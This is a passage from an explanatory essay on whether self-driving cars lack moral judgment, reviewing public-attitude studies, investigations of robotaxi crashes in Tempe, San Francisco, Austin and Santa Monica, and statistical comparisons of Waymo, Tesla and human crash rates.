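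People were also more willing to accept the computer when they could see that it had a better record than the doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants preferred the computer, compared with 72% when the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. So most people would accept a machine's decision if it was clearly more likely to save the child, although more than a quarter still chose the doctor.

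In another version of the study, each participant read about only one decision-maker, along with the average success rate for doctors. This time the higher success rate made no significant difference, and people still found the doctor more acceptable. This matters for cars because most people see them one at a time. A pedestrian watching a robotaxi approach doesn't see its injury rate next to the average human driver's, and a news report about a crash usually describes one car.

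### Blaming robots and people differently

People also judge a machine's choice by somewhat different standards from a human's. Scheutz and Malle describe a trolley problem that allows a direct comparison. A runaway train in a mine will kill four people unless somebody diverts it towards one. In some versions a human repairman has to decide, and in others a repair robot.

Participants in the early experiments expected the robot, more strongly than the human, to sacrifice one person to save the others. Three later studies by Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, again found a difference in blame. People blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but they blamed the robot more for doing nothing.

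If the same pattern holds for cars, the public might sympathise with a human driver who followed Davnall's advice to brake in a straight line and hit five people, but ask why a computer hadn't steered towards the one person on the pavement. A manufacturer anxious about blame could then be tempted to program riskier manoeuvres. But this is a guess, because the outcomes are certain for the robot in the mine and not for a car.

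People also care whether those a robot saves are innocent, not only how many it saves. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people about a rescue in which doing nothing wasn't an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent accident victim than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident, so a car that only counted lives would make the less popular choice in that situation.

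People can agree about what should happen and still assign blame differently. In *AI in the Sky*, participants judged either a human drone pilot or an artificial agent that had to decide whether to launch a missile. Among those willing to judge a machine morally, more than 80% thought the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding, but they blamed the human and the machine differently. The study's explanation is that people see a human pilot as part of a chain of command, which can justify his actions, and less readily see a machine that way. A bystander likewise sees only the car when looking at a robotaxi, although it also belongs to an organisation with engineers, managers and safety rules.

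### People who live with robotaxis

Most participants in these studies had probably never seen a driverless car. Later surveys suggest that familiarity makes people more accepting. In early 2025 the American motoring association AAA reported that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in it, up from 9% a year earlier, while about six in ten were afraid to. In San Francisco, where Waymo's cars are a common sight, a July 2025 poll by GrowSF, a local political group, found that 67% of voters supported robotaxis, up from 44% in 2023.

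The change within San Francisco is more informative than the gap between the city and the country, because the two surveys asked different questions and an unusual number of people in the city work in technology. Even so, someone may support robotaxis because they are quiet or because there is no driver to talk to, without approving of how the cars make moral decisions.

No well-known experiment has repeated Bigman and Gray's driving study with people who meet robotaxis every day. Such people would have more evidence to judge by, such as whether the cars wait for pedestrians and how close they come to cyclists. The original participants read only a sentence or two about "an autonomous computer program".

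## When self-driving cars have caused harm, was missing morality the cause?

Investigators have studied a few real crashes in enough detail to tell which part of the driving went wrong. The car may have failed to detect something, detected it but predicted its movement wrongly, or had the right information and chosen badly. The company may also have tested or supervised the car so poorly that somebody was likely to get hurt. If machines drive badly because they lack morality, the car itself should have made the bad choice, and a person with ordinary moral sense should have done better at that moment. The crashes also show whether cars have to choose between victims.

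### Tempe, March 2018

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was the first pedestrian to die after a self-driving car hit her. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a modified Volvo SUV hit her at 39 miles per hour. Uber was testing its driving software in the car, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

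The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to find their causes rather than to assign blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
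|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
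| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The radar first detected the pedestrian when she was about 350 feet away. The car could have stopped in less than 150 feet, even within the limits its software placed on braking. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't track her steady movement across the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane.

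The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and doing so might not have been enough. It didn't treat pedestrians away from a crosswalk as likely to cross the road. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's movement, and only while it kept recognising them as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, so that the software could check that the danger was real or the employee could take over. Uber worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After that second, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. Braking couldn't prevent it, and Uber had not designed the car to brake hard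 just to make a collision less severe. So the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently, 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

The car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when it registered the emergency. By a rough calculation, it would have hit her at under 20 mph if it had immediately braked as hard as the software ever allowed. But the software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, which would have raised the impact speed to about 35 mph.

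The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The car never had to choose between victims, since it could have braked for Herzberg without much danger to anyone else. It mostly failed at recognising her and predicting her path, but the rule against braking to soften a crash was a moral choice. Uber's engineers, who had whatever moral sense people have, made that choice. They had to weigh false alarms, which can themselves cause crashes, against the harm to a pedestrian if an alarm was real, and they relied on the employee to intervene when the car did not brake.

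A critic could still say that the software lacked something a decent driver has. A driver who sees an unfamiliar shape in a dark road often slows down before knowing what it is, because it might be a person. Uber's software instead treated anything it couldn't identify as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

But Uber fixed this without programming the car to make moral judgments. It changed the software to keep track of an object's earlier positions, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake even when that could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. The engineers knew which crash they were preparing for, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the car would handle other unexpected situations.

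The car also had a human operator whose job was to prevent such a crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The street was lit, and in a later test a police officer could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

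An attentive person would probably have done better, but the operator was distracted, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for failing to assess risks, supervise its operators or deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people watching a reliable machine to stop paying attention. In autumn 2017 Uber had gone from two employees per car to one, partly to run more cars. It recorded its operators on video but rarely checked the recordings. Its training included pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, so the company knew that people do this when it tested software that hardly allowed for it.

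### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, then left the scene. The impact threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked but hit her too.

The car's next actions are the best evidence for the argument that machines need morality. According to Luu's notes on the investigation, the car stopped, then started moving again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, reaching about 7 mph, before stopping for good. She survived with serious injuries.

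Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's report. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. It classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact rather than stay where it was. Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor bump because it clears the road.

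Here too, the car did not have to choose between victims. Staying where it was would at worst have caused a traffic jam.

Almost any human driver who had just hit a woman and could no longer see her would wonder where she had gone. The driver would still be concerned for her, and would get out and look under the car without needing a rule to do so. The robotaxi had no accurate record of where the woman was, and nothing made it treat her disappearance as a reason to stay still. The failure was more than a sensor problem, because a person in the driver's seat couldn't have seen under the car either.

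Feelings may matter here as well as judgment. A driver who has just hit someone is usually horrified, which makes it hard to think about anything except the victim. A machine without feelings needs some other way to set aside its ordinary goals. But fear can also make people behave worse, and the driver who hit the woman first presumably had human feelings and still drove away.

The reply is that better sensing and a better rule would also have prevented the dragging. Exponent found that one of the car's side cameras had the woman's lower legs in view the whole time. Cruise could also have programmed the car to stay still after a possible collision with a person until somebody had checked where that person was. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change what they did after a crash.

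This reply shows that a car can behave properly in that situation without feelings, but it leaves out how the rule came about. Cruise wrote it after a woman was severely injured, whereas an ordinary driver could have worked it out on the spot. The case therefore supports the claim that the car lacked moral judgment, though Cruise could give the new rule to its whole fleet at once.

A crash in Dallas on 7 August 2026 began in much the same way. According to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, police said that a car hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. He later died in hospital. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Waymo had no passengers and had slowed before the impact. Police said it stopped afterwards, which it did not need a conscience to do. The comparison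 is rough, though, since the man may not have ended up under the car, and the details come from police and the company rather than a full investigation.

That October, a pedestrian also died after a Tesla, reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode, hit him on a motorway in Vallejo, California (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). That mode only assists a human driver, so the case is weaker evidence about cars that drive themselves.

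### What Cruise told the regulators

The morning after the San Francisco crash, Cruise met officials to explain what had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later acknowledged that one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at that meeting.

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that Cruise said it had tried to send regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, but that only part of it got through because of "internet connectivity issues". That might explain why the officials didn't see the dragging, but not why nobody told them about it. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that the law firm described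 executives who took an adversarial approach to regulators, and that GM blamed poor leadership.

The law firm's report has limits of its own. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's. It does record that Cruise mentioned the dragging in a later written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

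Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned, and that the company dismissed nine other executives and said it was "profoundly remorseful". Sparrow would say the car could never have felt remorse. But it was people who failed to tell officials about the dragging, and more morality in the car would not have prevented that.

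### The school buses in Austin

When Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses, it can look as if the cause is a machine that doesn't understand why children matter. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that, according to Texas officials, Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and a December 2025 recall, which updated the software in 3,067 cars.

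One of the incidents after the recall turns out to be more complicated. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. An empty Waymo was coming the other way. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary findings, describes what happened:

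1. The Waymo stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
5. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same.

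Nobody was hurt. The car stopped correctly, then drove on after a human gave it a wrong answer. Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus. This event is therefore poor evidence that a decision is safer when someone with a moral sense makes it.

Still, a careful driver wouldn't have needed to ask. Even if a passenger had told her that the bus's signals were off, she would have seen the flashing lights and stayed where she was. The Waymo's software was uncertain enough to request an answer, but it stopped accounting for that uncertainty once it received one. Waymo could have designed it to stay put if the answer conflicted with what the cameras showed, or to ask a second person when children might be at risk, so company practice was partly at fault. After an investigation of several companies, Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained to NHTSA that the industry was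 "deeply opaque" about its reliance on remote staff, whose qualifications and locations varied.

The remote assistant's mistake may not explain the other incidents, which the NTSB is still investigating. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March, more than three months after the recall. The safety researcher Phil Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. This weakens the usual reassurance that a company can correct a mistake in every car at once, because it can do that only if its engineers understand the mistake.

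Human drivers also pass school buses illegally very often. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's school district recorded thousands of these violations in the same school year, and that officials said human drivers committed the vast majority. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so the totals don't show which are more likely to pass a bus. Most people who pass one probably know that they should stop, which makes theirs a moral mistake, while nothing suggests that the Waymo passed the bus out of impatience.

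### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where a line of cars was waiting at a stop sign on the other side of the road. The girl got out of the last car in the line and ran out from behind a large SUV, across the road in front of the Waymo. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

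Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A collision at 14 mph involves more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's fast reaction spared her a much worse injury.

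The model sets a high standard for the Waymo in one way, because its imaginary driver never looks away from the road and real drivers do. But it also assumes that this driver approaches the danger as the Waymo did, so it leaves out whether a person would already have been driving more slowly when the child appeared.

A car's speed before braking matters a great deal. Braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop a car going nearly 16 mph in the same distance. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the crash happened in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet after the end of a 15-mph zone. If the car had kept to the lower limit for about two more seconds, it would probably have stopped before reaching the student.

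NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution". Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA also plans to examine whether Waymo's cars keep to the speed limits around schools. Both agencies' findings are preliminary.

The argument about morality is more plausible here than it looks from Waymo's comparison. A thoughtful driver who has just stopped outside a school at drop-off time expects a child to run out from between the waiting cars, and she may crawl past them whatever the speed limit. That would be a moral choice in Goodall's sense. But many parents drive past schools at more than 17 mph. The Waymo may have fallen short of how people ought to drive, though it may well have done better than they usually do, and its reaction once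 the girl appeared was probably better than almost anyone's.

Engineers could also make the car slow down near schools without solving any deep problem in ethics. The car would need data on the school's hours or a way to detect children nearby, and its cost function would need a larger penalty for speed there.

### Ambulances, fires and floodwater

In the Austin and Santa Monica cases, engineers had obvious reasons to prepare for school buses and running children. Emergency scenes are a harder test of judgment because they vary so much. A driver may need to stop, reverse, mount the kerb or ignore a red light to let an ambulance through.

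On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to companies about what NHTSA called a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. The letter, quoted at length in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), describes cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", which sounds like an engineering fault. CBT News reports that he also compared the cars to people who obstruct emergency crews and face fines or jail.

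The Dallas Observer (2026) describes a video of a Waymo blocking an ambulance near a mass shooting that killed three people in Austin on 1 March. On 28 May, an explosion in Dallas destroyed a block of flats and killed three people. Hoodline's *Dallas Constable Shoves Stalled Waymo From Firefighters' Lane in Deadly Blast Chaos* (2026) reports that police video taken afterwards shows a constable dealing with a Waymo that had stalled in a lane the firefighters needed. It is hard to know whether delays like these have caused deaths, since a patient who dies might have died anyway.

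These cases are the closest real examples of the fire hose lying across the street. Perception may explain some of them, if the software didn't recognise a flare or classified smoke as fog. But a car can recognise everything in the scene and still fail to select a suitable action. When a robotaxi can't find a way to continue, it commonly stops, which is a good default on an ordinary street. Like the Cruise cars' default of pulling over after a minor collision, stopping is meant to keep people safe. A person who understands that purpose can see that it makes no sense to stop in front of an ambulance or pull over with somebody under the car. Software that has only the default can't detect when following it does more harm than good.

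People don't always understand either, and some freeze when they hear a siren. But a driver who freezes can respond when a firefighter shouts and waves at her, while firefighters may have to push an empty robotaxi or wait for the company to move it. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the state now plans to penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. A delay that long could be dangerous for someone who is bleeding.

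The problem persisted in November. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video from San Francisco in which a Waymo tries to get around police cars during a traffic break, when police hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo may have treated the police cars as slow vehicles to overtake. A human driver would normally realise that the police were blocking the road on purpose, even without having heard of a traffic break.

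The clearest example of a bad choice rather than bad perception involved no people. In April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded road in San Antonio during severe storms. *Waymo's Robotaxi Problem Is Getting Harder to Ignore* (Dallas Express, 2026), citing Reuters and regulatory filings, reports that the car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it into a creek.

If a passenger had been inside, the same choice could have killed them. Human drivers also make this mistake regularly, sometimes with their families in the car, usually because they think the water is shallower than it is. The Waymo may have misjudged the depth too, in which case its mistake was partly factual. Waymo could forbid its cars to enter standing water, but then they would stop at every puddle.

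## Do self-driving cars cause more harm than human drivers?

To tell whether a fleet of self-driving cars hurts more people than human drivers would over the same distance, researchers need to compare crash rates. Crash investigations can show how a car went wrong, but not how often crashes happen. The worst crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before researchers can estimate their rate reliably.

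### How many miles it takes

Goodall worked through the problem in 2014, following a calculation by Bryant Walker Smith. In 2009, vehicles on American roads were in one fatal crash per 65 million miles. Suppose a self-driving car is exactly as dangerous as that. Because fatal crashes come more or less at random, the car could still be lucky for a long time. Its chance of driving M miles without one is

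P(no fatal crash) = e^(−M / 65 million)

A car only as safe as a human driver has a 37% chance of driving 65 million miles without a fatal crash, so a clean record over that distance proves little. The chance falls to 1% at about 300 million miles, which is 65 million times the natural logarithm of 100 (about 4.6). A car therefore needs to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone can say with 99% confidence that it is safer than human drivers. Here, 99% confidence means that a car no safer than a human driver would have such a record at most one time in a hundred, not that there is a 99% chance the car is safer.

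Human drivers crash about once every 160,000 miles, so the test is much shorter if it counts crashes of every kind, requiring about 725,000 miles without one. By April 2013, Google's cars had driven 435,000 miles, with test drivers ready to step in.

A fatal crash lengthens the test but doesn't end it. If the car has had k fatal crashes, and human drivers would have had m on average over the same distance, the 99% standard requires

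e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^k/k!) = 0.01

| Fatal crashes so far | m | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 300 million |
| 1 | 6.6 | 430 million |
| 2 | 8.4 | 550 million |
| 5 | 13.1 | 850 million |
| 10 | 20.1 | 1.3 billion |

The calculation assumes that the distance is set in advance, since a company that stops counting when its record looks good can make luck look like safety. It also assumes that the car's driving stays the same, but companies often update their software.

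### One crash in London

A single crash is even weaker evidence than 65 million clean miles. On 27 June 2026, a Waymo turning right off the Old Kent Road in south London hit a motorcyclist coming the other way. The motorcyclist could stand and walk, and declined an ambulance. O'Malley (2026), in the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, describes how a photograph of the scene spread on the social network Bluesky, where many people took it as conclusive proof that self-driving cars were dangerous. Waymo then told him that an employee had been driving the car manually.

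O'Malley concluded that the crash was another example of the risk of letting humans drive. This is the same mistake in the other direction. Even if the software had been driving, one crash could not show whether self-driving cars were safer than human drivers, because a fleet ten times as safe and a fleet ten times as dangerous would both sometimes hit somebody. He also wrote that nobody was dying or getting hurt in the robotaxi services already running, but Waymo's own figures contradict this.

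News coverage makes this mistake easy because it reports crashes without the miles driven. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) gives the example of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymos that had stopped at dark junctions made the local news. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon at the American health system Geisinger, notes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers, mostly without that attention.

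### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% range |
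|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the top two rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The last column is a simple estimate of how much chance could have affected Waymo's count. It treats the human rate as exact, which is reasonable because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so chance has little effect on their rate. But it doesn't allow for mistakes in how Waymo worked out that rate. The count of serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo leaves a case out until a police report confirms how bad the injury was.

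Waymo employees led the studies behind this method, which were published in a peer-reviewed journal. The company must by law send its crash reports to NHTSA, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. This gives some protection against wishful thinking but less against misleading crash reports, which are a plausible concern given Cruise's dealings with regulators.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers led by Eric Teoh reviewed 736 crashes that several companies had reported between 2021 and 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymos with no human driver were involved in 64 of these police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles.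 TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes. If its cars were in fact no safer than people, the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 140 crashes when sorting them. However, the study relies on Waymo for the mileage, which companies have no duty to publish.

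Insurance claims are another measure of harm, because people who think a robotaxi damaged their car or injured them have good reason to file one. Luigi Di Lillo of the reinsurance company Swiss Re led a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, with Waymo employees among the co-authors. They found nine property damage claims, where human drivers would have had about 78, and two injury claims instead of about 26. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that these reductions fall from 88% and 92% to 86% and 90% when Waymo is compared with human drivers in recent cars that have modern safety features. With only two injury claims, chance could have exaggerated the reduction in injuries, and the true figure could be as low as about 70%.

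### Is the comparison fair?

The average human driver is not a very high standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading messages. Streetsblog USA (2026) complained that this standard is far too low. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of replacing the driving that happens now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

Waymo's comparison is the right one for public health, but careful drivers are a better comparison for the argument about morality, since a drunk driver is a poor example of moral judgment. Even on the generous assumption that careful driving would prevent half of the human injury crashes in the table, human drivers would have had 512 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's 183 would still be 64% fewer.

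Police records also miss many crashes by human drivers. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raised its injury crash rate for human drivers. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's estimated reduction in such crashes falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo made no such correction for serious injuries, so that comparison may understate the benefit.

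Other mistakes make robotaxis look worse than they are. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. People also confuse the number of crashes with the number of vehicles that crash. American drivers have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but because many crashes involve two or more vehicles, about 3.3 vehicles crash per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would look about 70% worse if its rate were compared with the 1.9 figure.

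These choices can change the size of the result a lot. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the 35% figure. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than the human rate.

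Another common objection is that the cars drive on easier roads, which Waymo's comparison only partly corrects for. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and it leaves out motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. But Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and the five cities get hardly any snow. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more late at night. And a company can suspend its service in a storm, when many people still have to drive.

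The record is therefore good evidence about these cities but weaker evidence about conditions like Minneapolis in January. The paper on pricing liability treats this as a problem for insurers, who must price a fleet with a long record in some conditions and almost none in others.

Waymo's crash rate measures the software and its remote human assistants together, so a low injury rate doesn't prove that the software has good judgment by itself. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars crossed, without crashing, more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out, but they asked for help faster than the staff could answer, and some of them stopped in the road. Still, remote advice takes seconds to arrive, so it can't be the reason a car brakes in time for a child. The crash rate also leaves out harm without a collision, such as delaying an ambulance.

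It isn't yet clear whether self-driving cars cause more or fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Its cars have been in some, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. At the national rate Goodall used, human drivers would have about four fatal crashes in 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have about an 8% chance of having one or none over that distance.

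The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the company was testing its own software, and only on crashes that involved human mistakes. The software could avoid all of those mistakes and still kill someone in a way no human driver would.

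Finally, cheap robotaxis might lead people to travel more. Waymo says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out the safety benefit, but this understates the increase needed. If each mile brings 80% fewer crashes, people would have to travel five times as far to have as many crashes as before.

### Other companies' cars

Nobody can make the same comparison for most other fleets. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but couldn't calculate a rate because Zoox doesn't publish its mileage. Baidu runs one of the world's largest fleets, but no well-known independent study compares injuries from Chinese robotaxis with those from local drivers.

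Tesla began removing the human safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. In July, it announced that the robotaxis had driven over 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. By the end of September, that distance had reached almost 2 million miles, with 24 reported crashes, according to a newsletter by Motorhead (2026), *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*.

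The newsletter's title overstates the evidence. Tesla's 24 reported crashes in 2 million miles come to 12 per million, about three times the human rate in the IIHS study. But that study counted only crashes serious enough to report to the police. If 22% of Tesla's reports met that standard, as in the older data, its rate would be about 2.6 per million, below the human rate. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because NHTSA has since stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents. So the public data don't show whether Tesla's robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

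It isn't clear whether the reports reflect the software's driving or a person's. Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes, three of them since January, in which a remote employee was steering the car. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describe no such case.

Tesla's Cybercab, a newer model built as a robotaxi, had eight crashes in the two months after its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, November 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that the four crashes in driverless service happened at about 8 km/h or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened during high-speed trials with a test driver. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified fatal crashes from partly redacted federal records, but these involved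 Tesla's driver-assistance systems, not its robotaxis.

### Who still gets hurt?

A self-driving fleet could reduce injuries overall and still put more of the remaining risk on certain people. Pedestrians are injured in 4% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 9% of those expected from human drivers. These figures don't fit the fear that companies would protect their customers at everyone else's expense, which dates back to the debate about cars that sacrifice pedestrians or passengers.

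Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, 88 of 183, are between vehicles travelling one behind the other. Waymo doesn't report how many of these had its car in front, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that IIHS found Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind only 40% less often. People driving into Waymos therefore probably cause much of the remaining harm.

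The public data can't show whether the benefit differs by age, race or income. NHTSA's form records the worst injury in each crash, but not how many people were hurt.

Researchers have instead tested the software that finds pedestrians in images. Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern, then at Georgia Tech, labelled the skin tone of pedestrians in a large set of photographs taken from cars. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), they reported that standard detection programs were on average about five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin. The gap remained after they accounted for the time of day and for pedestrians who were partly hidden.

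Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors in 2023. The detectors found adults about 20 percentage points more often than children, and light-skinned people about 7.5 points more often than dark-skinned people. The revised version of the paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, emphasizes age. Children are smaller in the picture, which probably explains part of the age gap.

A self-driving car takes many images a second, so missing someone in one of them needn't matter. Suppose a detector misses a child in 40% of images and an adult in 20%, and that each miss is independent of the others. It will miss the child in five images in a row about 1% of the time, and the adult about 0.03% of the time. Both failures are rare, but the child is 32 times as likely as the adult to be missed in all five images, compared with twice as likely in a single image. The real numbers would be different,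 because whatever hides a child in one image usually hides her in the next.

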